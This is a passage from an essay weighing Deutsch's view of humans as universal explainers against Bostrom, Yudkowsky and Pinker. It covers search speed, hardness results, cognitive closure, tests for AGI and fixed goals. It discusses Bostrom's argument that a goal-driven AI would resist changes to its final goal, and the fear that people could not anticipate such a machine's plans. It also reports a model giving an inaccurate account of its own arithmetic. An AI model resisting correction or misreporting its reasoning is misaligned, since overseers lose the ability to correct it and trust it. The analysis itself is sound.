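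Older children sometimes fail at a task because of a theory they hold, which has no clear parallel in animals. In 1974 Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children aged four to nine to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some of the blocks had a weight hidden in one end. The youngest children succeeded fairly often, by moving a block back and forth and feeling which way it tipped. Many six-year-olds did worse. They put every block down at its middle, and when a weighted one fell, they moved it more carefully to the exact middle, tried again, and finally declared that it was impossible to balance. Their theory that things balance in the middle made them fail at a task they could have done by touch. They later revised the theory to take account of weight. A test that counted balanced blocks would have rated the six-year-olds as less intelligent than the youngest children, even though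 the six-year-olds had begun to explain how blocks balance.

Pinker told Walker that children start with some core understanding of basic categories, which might seem to restrict the theories they can form. But they get past at least some of their early assumptions, as the older children did with the blocks. In 1992 Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer asked 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. Some combined the flat ground they could see with the round Earth they had heard about, and said that people live on a flat surface inside a hollow ball. Later researchers blamed some of these answers on confusing questions. But the children had not learned the hollow ball idea from adults, and most people give it up by adulthood. This is good evidence that people create and replace explanations from an early age, but it doesn't settle whether there are assumptions that nobody can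 replace.

### From apes to people

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six or seven million years ago. A human brain has roughly three and a half times the volume of a chimpanzee's and mostly the same kinds of cells, but only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Deutsch both infer that a modest change in brains had an enormous effect, but they disagree about whether that could happen again.

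Yudkowsky regards the step from ape to human minds as a sample of what improvements in brain design can do. Natural selection has no foresight and depends on small changes that each help immediately, yet it took this step in a few hundred thousand generations. Engineers could change many parts together, and it would be odd if natural selection had already reached the best possible design. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that people are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one as soon as they were able to. Harris fears a machine that would stand in relation to us as we do to chickens or chimpanzees.

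Deutsch compared the step to the change from letter numerals to place value. It had a huge effect because it removed a limit, and no later step can remove that limit again. Harris summed up the view by saying that "we just barely crossed the finish line into infinity", though on this account it doesn't matter that we only just crossed it.

Deutsch also has to explain why so little happened for so long afterwards. In the 2019 essay, he dates thinking to before our own species, when our ancestors were already making clothes and campfires. He argues that if natural selection had favoured the ability to innovate, progress would have taken off as soon as thinkers existed. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, and a typical generation saw no improvement that could have given inventors an advantage. He concludes that selection favoured people who could faithfully preserve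 useful knowledge, and that the culture they preserved also drove the evolution of larger memories. Their societies trained children to dread anything new, which disabled the creativity the children had used to learn the culture. When Harris asked him to imagine a world in which nobody could begin to understand Turing, Deutsch replied that this nightmare had lasted for almost all of human existence.

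People and their ancestors did make stone hand axes of much the same general type for more than a million years. Deutsch infers from this stasis that societies suppressed new ideas, but he has little independent evidence that they did. Populations were also small, so inventions were rare and easily lost. Deutsch grants that population matters but denies that it has ever been the main factor, citing ancient Athens, which achieved far more than much larger societies. The makers of the early hand axes, whose brains were about two thirds the size of ours, may also have been able to explain some things but not as much as we can, which would mean the capacity came in stages. If they had it in full, societies on three continents would all have had to suppress new ideas for a million years.

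Deutsch can explain the more recent past more easily. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and nearly all the obvious differences between our way of life and a chimpanzee's, from farming to physics, appeared in the last 12,000 years without any known change in the brain that could account for them. Yudkowsky therefore credits the brain with much that culture did when he compares chimpanzees with people who build rockets. Hanson objected along these lines in his debate with Yudkowsky, arguing that the ability to share and accumulate what each person learned set humans apart.

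Yudkowsky can answer that chimpanzees don't learn physics even when people raise them. Bonobos, their close relatives, have learned some of the skills that language requires. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues compared Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people, with a two-year-old girl. They gave each 660 spoken requests, many of them unusual, such as to put one object in another. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly and the girl 66%. The girl went on to speak like any other child, but Kanzi never got much beyond short combinations of symbols. So an ape can acquire part of what seems to be a single human ability, as one would expect if the ability had separate parts, but exposure to human culture was not enough for Kanzi to acquire the rest.

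The step from apes to people is good evidence that a fairly small change in a brain can make an immense difference to what an animal finds out. It is weaker evidence that a similar change would put another mind as far beyond us as we are beyond apes. Chimpanzees given the falling block didn't look underneath it, whereas people shown something they don't understand usually ask why it happens, and can go on asking. A better mind might find answers far sooner than we would, but we would be in the chimpanzees' position only if it also found some that we could never learn to follow.

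## Whether a machine could understand what no person can

Even if Deutsch is right that people can create and understand every explanation that any mind can, a machine could still reach explanations that people would need a thousand years to find, or perhaps to understand. How much that matters depends on what the machine would have more of than people, and on whether people could get more of it soon enough.

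### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superior mind. One of them, speed superintelligence, would find the outside world very slow, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for a reading group on his book. If it ran a million times faster than a human mind, waiting a day for the result of an experiment would feel like waiting 2,700 years. A collective superintelligence, which is made up of many minds, is best at tasks that divide into parts. The summary's example of a task that divides poorly is looking up a fact on the internet. One person working ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner.

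A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains this by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it. Someone with face blindness, for instance, may think as fast as anyone else but still have to recognise friends by their voices and clothes.

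He expects digital minds to have large advantages in hardware. Their components would be ten million times faster than neurons, signals would travel between them about two million times faster, and the number of components wouldn't be limited by the size of a skull. Engineers could also copy and edit the software, and give it dedicated programs, comparable to the brain's visual system, for subjects that people have to reason about slowly.

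Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, would have time to design a better one. He also grants in a note that people could carry out the steps of any computation, though very slowly. So he and Deutsch disagree more about how much that slowness matters than about what is possible in principle.

Deutsch told Patel that such hardware advantages come down to speed and memory, which people can increase by using the faster computer themselves. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Even if they could, how much the extra speed and memory would help is an open question.

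### What speed is worth

In a search for a proof or a design among 2ⁿ candidates, with no clue where to look, each extra bit raises *n* by one and doubles the number of candidates. A computer that checks a billion candidates a second gets through about 2⁵⁵ in a year. A computer a million times faster gets through about 2⁷⁵ in the same time, so it can handle only 20 more bits, because a million is about 2²⁰.

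Now suppose someone finds a method that rules out all but one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the candidates without checking them individually. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, this method shortens the search as much as a computer 10³⁰ times faster would.

| Searcher | Bits it can search in a year |
|---|---|
| A computer that checks a billion candidates a second | 55 |
| A computer a million times faster | 75 |
| A million of the faster computers | 95 |
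| The original computer with a method that removes 100 bits | 155 |

Faster hardware could not provide that factor. An ordinary computer has to erase information as it works, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. If each check used only that minimum at room temperature, a computer 10³⁰ times faster than the original would need about 16 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

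Chess programs show the same thing on a smaller scale. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 a second. Deutsch writes in his 2019 essay that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more narrowly to promising moves. His claim ignores faster hardware, which certainly helped, but it supports the view that methods matter more.

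Extra speed helps least with blind search. If the work grows only with the square of a problem's size, a millionfold speed-up lets a machine handle problems a thousand times as large. A mind that thought a million times faster would also do a million years of thinking each year, and could use that time to look for better methods. This is one reason Bostrom believes a speed superintelligence could turn itself into a quality superintelligence.

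Deutsch could say that a better method only saves time and memory. In that sense he is right, but then "only speed and memory" covers nearly everything people mean by intelligence. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to a certain length and what a particular person would say next in each. A machine with this table could converse just as that person would, without reasoning. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, so a thinking program differs from it in being small and fast enough to exist. Aaronson argues that when two running times differ enough, we have to treat the difference as qualitative too. He compares it to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

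### Hard problems and superhuman machines

Mathematics might set a limit on how good methods can be. Aaronson explains the main open question, which computer scientists call P versus NP. A problem is in P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is in NP if some method can check a proposed solution that quickly, as with a jigsaw or a Sudoku. If P and NP were the same, a computer could find a proof in a reasonable time whenever a theorem had a reasonably short one. Kurt Gödel saw in 1956 that machines could then replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

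Nearly all specialists assume that P and NP differ, in which case no general method makes every search of this kind easy. Some writers conclude from this that AI can't get far ahead of people. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes one such argument, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of the AI's own level. Branwen replies that the AI could at least copy itself, which would produce a mind at 100% of its level with very little work.

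He also argues that results about hardness usually concern exact answers to the most difficult cases, which few people need. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, and blind search can't solve large cases of it. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points, which has more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes, and a route within 0.05% of the shortest for a map of 1.9 million cities.

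Small advantages can also add up. Branwen compares the peak rating of the world chess champion Magnus Carlsen, 2,882, with that of a leading program from 2016, 3,358. By the rating formula, the program should score about 94% against him in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

These replies show that hardness results don't put a ceiling on machines just above the human level, but they don't show how far above it machines could get. Aaronson notes that people have been much better than programs at some searches because people notice a general reason why the search must fail. His example is fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. Anyone can see, without searching, that this is impossible, but large classes of programs, given the problem as a logical formula, have to try an exponential number of arrangements, however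 fast they run.

A method that narrows a search by 100 bits rejects all but one in 10³⁰ candidates, and it may reject the correct one too if it rests on a mistaken assumption. This danger is Deutsch's reason for denying that the design of chess programs could lead to AGI. A machine that far surpassed us at finding explanations would have to invent ways of narrowing the search and also notice when they were mistaken. Deutsch thinks people already do both. The calculation shows how much a machine would gain by doing both better, but it doesn't show that any machine will.

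### Learning a method in time

Deutsch can reply that methods are knowledge, and that people can learn what others have discovered. Learning a method usually takes far less time than inventing it. Civilisations took thousands of years to develop place value and long multiplication, and children now learn both in a few years.

Learned methods also help people get round the limits of their memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to set it up again. A master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master had learned from years of practice to see groups of pieces as single items, without acquiring a larger memory.

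People can learn a little from machines that can't explain what they do. In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They showed examples of these patterns to four grandmasters, who then solved more puzzles of the same sort than before. This supports Deutsch, although solving a few more puzzles is much less than playing like AlphaZero.

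Time is a more serious problem for his reply. Suppose that machines create one new branch of mathematics every year, and that a capable person needs ten years to master each. Over a forty-year career, that person could master four of the forty new branches. They could in principle understand any of the others, but they would not have time to learn them.

*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) is a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog by Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Sahai recalls fellow students who could understand new mathematics, but so much more slowly than the best students that most gave it up. He thinks every mathematician will soon know how they felt, because the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas as well as calculations. He proposes having many research groups, each of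 which would spend a term or a year working to understand one set of ideas from an AI system, with help from AI systems.

Sahai's plan assumes that people can understand the ideas if they share the work, so it fits Deutsch's view of the human mind. It also concedes that individuals won't keep up. Groups may not keep up either, because people have to read each other's work, and each person's time for reading stays the same however many researchers join. A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the way scientists organise and publicise their work. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought it more likely that the easy discoveries had already been made, since each of his own experiments had to be much harder than the one before. He doubted that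 progress would continue at the same rate if the scientific workforce shrank to its size in the 1700s. Neither claim is well established, but both are reasons not to expect understanding to grow in proportion to the number of mathematicians.

### Adding speed and memory to people

Deutsch's more direct remedy is to give people the same technology as AGIs, which he sees as a continuation of writing and tallying. But using a fast computer is different from thinking fast. A calculator gives an engineer a square root instantly, but it doesn't help her understand the bridge she is designing any faster.

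The record of games is also discouraging. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person and a program together could beat a program alone. Branwen writes that by 2018 a human partner no longer added anything to the best Go programs. The person in such a team has access to all the machine's speed but cannot use it.

To speed up thought, engineers would have to change the brain or replace it. The best-known implants restore abilities lost to illness. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues described a woman with motor neurone disease whose implant turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the memory system of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, and the patients' recall of pictures improved by about a third. This is closer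 to Deutsch's idea, but it is nothing like the millionfold speed-up he would have to match.

A faster connection to a computer might make little difference, because the brain seems to be the bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in a 2025 paper that people take in information and act on it at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. At that rate, a person awake for 16 hours a day would handle about 10¹⁰ bits in fifty years, or a little over a gigabyte. Knowledge can help a person get more from each bit, as it did for the chess master. But an explanation that no one could compress below a few gigabytes would take more than a lifetime to absorb.

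A complete copy of a person's mind running on a computer would escape this limit. To make one, researchers would need to know at least how the neurons connect and how each of them behaves. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but the map alone isn't enough to run that brain as a program. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. Deutsch may still be right about what technology could eventually do. But if AGIs come first, they could use any new hardware at once, while people would have to wait for advances in neuroscience.

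### Consulting a machine and understanding it

For now, people have to consult a machine to benefit from its thinking, and whether they also gain its understanding depends on what understanding requires. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a procedure that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Many people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few could quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the same fact answers both questions. By this standard, someone who has a machine's answer but can't answer further questions about it hasn't learned much.

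A person can even be certain of a result without learning anything else about it. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them again, and the friend says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the man can be sure that the balls differ without knowing what the difference looks like. Computer scientists have developed this idea into zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

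Very long proofs by computer leave mathematicians in a similar position. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The computer's proof took up 200 terabytes. At 10 bits a second, a person would need five million years to read it, and about 1,700 years to read even the compressed version of 68 gigabytes.

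Nobody will ever read this proof, but it doesn't show that a machine understood something people can't. The program worked through a vast number of cases without producing an explanation of why the limit is 7,825. People understand how the program works and why the result follows if it worked correctly. The result may also have a short explanation that nobody has noticed, just as the pigeon problem has a short one, so the length of a machine's proof is a poor guide to whether people could understand the result.

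In other cases, people struggle to understand an argument because it is badly written. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn says that AI systems are much better at solving mathematical problems than at communicating the solutions. A solution may be correct and contain important new ideas, but be so cryptic and needlessly complicated that it is miserable to read. Cohn compares this with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand the proof. Cohn gives Mochizuki the benefit of the doubt, but many experts think the proof is wrong. So when people can't follow an argument, they may not be able to tell whether it is too deep for them, badly explained or mistaken.

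According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao thinks proofs made with AI can reach the result while losing much of what mathematicians gain by finding it themselves, such as expertise, new research directions and a record of instructive dead ends. He suggests automatically generating libraries of rough proofs that people could then improve. This would recover some of what is lost, but only as fast as people can work. Cohn adds that no teacher or book can give anyone more than a superficial understanding, because each person has to question the ideas and reconstruct them. This is close to Deutsch's view of learning, and it makes it harder to accept his claim that people can simply use the faster computer. They can get its answers at once, but they have to create the understanding themselves, at human speed.

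Sahai explains why that might matter outside mathematics. He imagines an AI system designing a one-terawatt fusion power plant that works on principles no one had thought of. A mathematical proof that the plant is safe would apply only to a model of it, so people would have to judge whether the model was accurate. They would want to know, for example, what happens to the energy inside when the plant shuts down. The AI could answer these questions too, and Sahai takes seriously the suggestion that it should decide. But people would then be accepting a decision of enormous consequence for reasons that no human community understood.

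### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers reject the assumption that people are universal explainers. They think certain truths would stay out of our reach even if we had enough time, memory and clear writing. In the standard form of this idea, which Colin McGinn gave in 1989, a mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding that theory. Noam Chomsky's favourite comparison was with rats, which can learn many mazes but not, he said, one in which they must turn right at every prime-numbered fork. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that anyone who thinks the mind has a definite inborn structure should expect such limits, because a structure that suits a mind to some ideas may prevent it from having others.

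McGinn's main example was consciousness. He argued that we can observe our experiences only through introspection and our brains only through perception. Some property of the brain must connect the two, but neither introspection nor perception reveals it. We can't infer it either, he argued, because we only ever need more physical concepts to explain what we observe in the brain. He concluded that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that we can't grasp.

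The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists began with what they could see and touch, and arrived at curved spacetime and quantum states, which nobody has perceived. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that McGinn confuses being unable to grasp a theory intuitively with being unable to represent it correctly, which people may still do with the help of mathematics, diagrams and writing. In a later paper with Taner Edis, they added that arguments for fixed limits usually consider a single unaided brain. Scientists, however, work together and use instruments and notations, and no one has shown where their progress must stop.

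This is a good reply to McGinn, but it concedes something Deutsch needs. If people can represent a theory they can't grasp, they may have the correct theory without understanding it, like a person who works through an alien program on paper. Physicists who find quantum theory impossible to picture still seem to understand it by Aaronson's standard, because they can use it to answer questions nobody had asked before and can say why the answers follow. People who could only copy from a notebook would not meet that standard.

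Branwen makes the same point with an ant. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might work out everything that people do, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. The comparison is unfair to people, since an ant couldn't ask what the notebooks were for. But it is a reason not to infer understanding merely from the ability to carry out every step.

Rees's version is harder to answer with notebooks, because he thinks other beings may have brains specially adapted to concepts we lack. Deutsch answers, as he did about love, that an artificial device could do the work of any specialised part of a brain, and engineers could then connect it to a human brain. If he is right, no concept is beyond people who can add parts to their brains. But *The Beginning of Infinity* makes the stronger claim that people can understand everything with the brains they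 have now.

Nobody has produced an example of a truth that people cannot understand, and doing so would be hard, since anyone who could state the explanation would have gone some way towards understanding it. The most plausible candidate is an explanation that is too long for one person to understand and cannot be divided into parts. No single engineer understands every detail of an airliner, but one can understand the engines and another the controls, and each can rely on a summary of the other's work. People could not divide an explanation this way if every part depended on all the others. We don't know whether anything in the world requires such an explanation.

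### Beyond us in principle and in practice

An explanation is beyond us in principle if no amount of time, teaching or equipment would enable people to understand it. It is beyond us in practice if people could understand it, but not with the time and means they will actually have. The arguments for limits in principle are weak. McGinn's depends on a doubtful claim about how people form concepts, and Fodor's gives us reason to expect limits without showing that anything important lies beyond them. The case for limits in practice is much stronger, because most people already never understand most of what others have worked out.

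Nearly all forecasts of superintelligence require only that human understanding be limited in practice. A machine could outperform the best humans by as much as Bostrom's definition requires, using explanations that people would understand a century later. The fear that people couldn't control such a machine also requires only practical limits, because they would have to anticipate its plans before it carried them out. A limit in principle matters only for the stronger claim that people would be to the machine as chickens are to us, unable to follow its reasons however long and patiently it taught them.

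Deutsch's argument, if it succeeds, refutes this stronger claim but not the others. "Possible in principle" rules out very little. Aaronson points out that a tornado in a junkyard could in principle assemble an airliner, but the number of tornadoes needed would grow exponentially with the number of parts. To show that people would keep up with AGIs, Deutsch would need to show that people can speed up their minds and learn better methods about as fast as AGIs do, which his arguments about universality don't address.

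The distinction also affects what people should do. Training more mathematicians, writing better proofs and using implants would help if the limits on our understanding are practical, but would not help with explanations that are beyond us in principle. If the limits are practical, it would also help to wait to build Sahai's power plant until enough people understood why it was safe.

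## How to tell whether a machine creates explanations

A machine could surpass people in understanding only if it created explanations of its own, and people disagree about what would be evidence of that. Most researchers give a machine tasks and score the results. Deutsch believes no score could show that a machine thinks. He would ask where the knowledge in its output came from, what account it can give of its work, and whether it is free to change its goals.

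### Tests with a fixed criterion

In the test Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* (2025) notes that Turing offered this test instead of defining intelligence. According to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Turing test*, the test measures only how closely the answers resemble typical human answers, not whether they are correct.

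Deutsch objects in his 2019 essay that the Turing test needs a judge who can think, so programmers can't automate it unless they already have an AGI. Recruiting human judges over the internet and letting a program improve through millions of conversations would work only if a program that keeps judges unsure for longer is closer to being a person, and he sees no reason to expect this. An experiment from 2025 supports him, because instructions that didn't make a language model any better at thinking doubled how often it passed as the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a language model and then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang, but only 36% of the time without those instructions.

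A program can meet some other criteria with even less thought. Psychologists often treat an animal's ability to recognise itself in a mirror as a sign of self-awareness. In the Oxford Martin School version of "Creative blocks", Deutsch remarks that programmers could easily write a program that uses a mirror to infer facts about itself. He supposes nobody had bothered because the ability is fairly useless.

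A machine that does think can also fail to meet a fixed criterion. Deutsch points out in the 2019 essay that an AGI could learn to win at chess but might prefer the most interesting move to the winning one, or refuse to play. An examiner who counted wins would then rate it below an ordinary chess program. Deutsch also finds testing for disobedience paradoxical. He imagines a school that teaches disobedience and sets an exam in it, where pupils who skipped the exam would presumably earn credit for disobeying.

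His more general objection is that we can't specify in advance the correct outputs of a program that creates explanations, as we can for a program that converts temperatures. In a passage of "Creative blocks" that readers discuss in *[Link] David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch considers a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Whoever listed the acceptable explanations would already have created them, so the program's explanation wouldn't be new. One reader replied that a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data, without any list. Another answered that the difficulty is finding reasonable hypotheses quickly. The first reader is right that a test can recognise a solution without containing it, as AlphaEvolve's evaluator did with the graph problem. But we can't tell from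 data about galaxies whether a hypothesis explains dark matter or is a formula that merely fits the galaxies' motions.

### Authorship

Deutsch therefore asks who created the knowledge in a program's output. New output isn't enough. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker called ChatGPT "pretty creative" and cited a poem about electrons from Deutsch's own website. Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He told Naval that if Mozart were alive, an AI could not synthesise his next great work from his existing ones. To write it, a program would have to guess what problem Mozart was trying to solve.

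This distinction is hard to apply, because every new idea makes use of old ones. Naval cited Steve Jobs's saying that creativity is just mixing things together, and Deutsch objected only to the word "just". He said the design of a pterodactyl was nowhere in the DNA of its flightless ancestors, although evolution reached it by small changes to that DNA. Likewise, a long series of small changes could add up to something that was in none of a machine's sources, so a critic can't dismiss its work by showing that each step recombined existing material.

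You can test where knowledge comes from by removing a suspected source and seeing whether the performance gets worse. In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer sums by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans got almost all of them wrong. The horse had been responding to slight movements people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

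With a language model, there are more sources to rule out. An explanation may come from the training text, a reward its makers designed, or a hint in the user's question. It may also come partly from the user's choice among answers. Someone who asks a thousand times and publishes the best reply contributes about 10 bits of information, while a page of English contains well over a thousand, so by that measure the machine wrote nearly all of it. But Popper regards removing errors as an essential part of creating knowledge, and if only the user could tell the good reply from the other 999, the user supplied the criticism of the machine's guesses.

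Authorship is also hard to establish for people. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in his 1950 paper that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught or come from following well-known general principles.

### The Altman exchange

On 24 September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

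Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum theory (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*). In this scenario, the model could also tell the story of how it did so, including what problems it had been thinking about and why it decided to work on this one, but its output still looked like a language model's. Altman asked whether that would convince him. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*).

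Deutsch thereby accepted that text from a language model could be sufficient evidence of AGI, even if nobody had a theory of how the model thought. He was asking for evidence rather than proof, so this is consistent with what he told Naval in 2024, that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. He also told Naval that one can't explain the difference between Manhattan a thousand years ago and Manhattan today without invoking creativity, and a solution to quantum gravity would need the same kind of explanation. No person has solved that problem, so neither the model's makers nor its training text could have supplied the solution. This makes it much clearer than usual who the author is in Altman's example.

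Deutsch didn't concede that current models are AGIs, or that a solution without a story would be enough. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not translating prompts into output. Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering many subjects, which is a fair point if general intelligence means a wide range of abilities. Deutsch could answer that nobody knows which ideas quantum gravity requires, so a machine confined to a narrow range would be unlikely to find them. But this answer doesn't rule out a mind that can explain physics and nothing else.

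A machine's account of its own reasoning is the weakest part of the evidence, because language models can write plausible accounts of almost anything. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the one furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

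A story is therefore good evidence only if someone can check it. Historians check scientists' recollections against their notebooks and letters. Developers could save everything GPT-8 wrote while it worked and restart it from an earlier point with one thing changed. If it wrote that it chose quantum gravity because it noticed a contradiction in the theory of black holes, they could remove the passage about the contradiction and see whether it still chose the problem.

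### Creativity and obedience

Deutsch cares about how a machine chooses its problems because he thinks a creative mind must be free to change all its goals. His argument in Walker's dialogue and the 2019 essay has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will need.
2. A machine that can't consider certain ideas will therefore eventually get stuck.
3. Goals are ideas like any others.
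4. Therefore a machine that can't change its goals will also eventually get stuck.

Pinker accepts that knowledge should have no limits but denies that the same is true of goals. He follows Hume, who held that reason can tell us how to get what we want but can't by itself make us want anything. Pinker asked Deutsch why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave if nobody had given it a desire for freedom. It could look for a new melody or a new cure without wanting to get up and walk around. Deutsch replied that he wouldn't call such a system general, but that is only a choice about how to use the word "general".

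The mathematician Haggstrom (2022) takes Pinker's side. A reader of his blog asked whether an aligned AGI (one whose goals fit what people want) could think in any way that a human can. He answered that it could, because that is what makes it an AGI, and he called Deutsch's argument too weak to be worth rebutting again. He is too dismissive, but he relies on a sound distinction between considering an idea and adopting it. A crime novelist can work out in detail how to poison someone without wanting to do it. The second step of Deutsch's argument requires that a machine can consider every goal, but the conclusion requires that it can adopt them.

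Deutsch uses "obedient" to mean unable to disobey. He accepts that an AGI under threat might choose to comply, as people do. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful Soviet bomber while a prisoner of Stalin's secret police, so creative people can work well towards goals that others impose. But Tupolev could have refused, and Deutsch is describing machines whose makers have removed that possibility.

Bostrom gave Pinker's view a general form in 2012. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His standard example is a machine that wants only to make as many paper clips as possible. It might study physics or earn money to do this, and drop either whenever it found a better way to make paper clips. Bostrom argued that it would usually resist any change to its final goal, because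 a future version that wanted something else would make fewer paper clips. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which doesn't require the machine to question its final goal.

Deutsch's point that a creative machine needs changeable values to choose between approaches doesn't refute this. The approaches open to his machine of 1900, such as steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, were all ways of generating electricity. A machine could repeatedly revise how it ranked them while its final goal, generating electricity, stayed fixed.

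But revising subgoals isn't always enough. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed that there were exactly six planets because the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted between their orbits. Astronomers now count eight planets and don't expect any law of geometry to explain the number. A machine whose final goal was to derive the number six from geometry could have changed its methods forever without succeeding. With the final goal of understanding the planets, it could have abandoned that question and discovered, as Kepler later did, that their orbits are ellipses.

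A fixed goal restricts a machine less if its makers state it broadly, but it also gives the machine less guidance. A machine trying to understand the planets has to judge what counts as understanding them. Deutsch agrees with Popper that there is no criterion of truth, so the makers couldn't write one down, and the machine would have to create its own standards and improve them. This is a strong argument against fixing the standards by which a machine judges explanations, but a much weaker one against fixing what it uses explanations for. Bostrom's machine could revise all its ideas about metals and about what makes a theory good, and still keep the goal of making paper clips.

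Deutsch would expect such a machine to criticise its desire for paper clips too. It might well come to understand that the desire was an accident of programming. But understanding where a desire comes from doesn't necessarily weaken it. Many people believe they love their children because such love helped their ancestors' genes spread, and they don't love them any less.

In response to Deutsch's essay, Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *How to test for AGI?* (2021) asks what would happen if we enslaved AIs no more than nature has enslaved us to drives for sex and status. People have these drives and have created every explanation we know. Deutsch can reply that people are able to resist them. "Creative blocks" says that only a human brain can understand, among other things, that obeying one's own inborn instincts can be morally wrong. But people resist some drives less often than others.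 If engineers gave an AGI a desire to help people that was as strong as our desire to eat, it might act against that desire about as rarely as people go on hunger strike. Pinker might accept such an AGI even though it wouldn't be strictly obedient.

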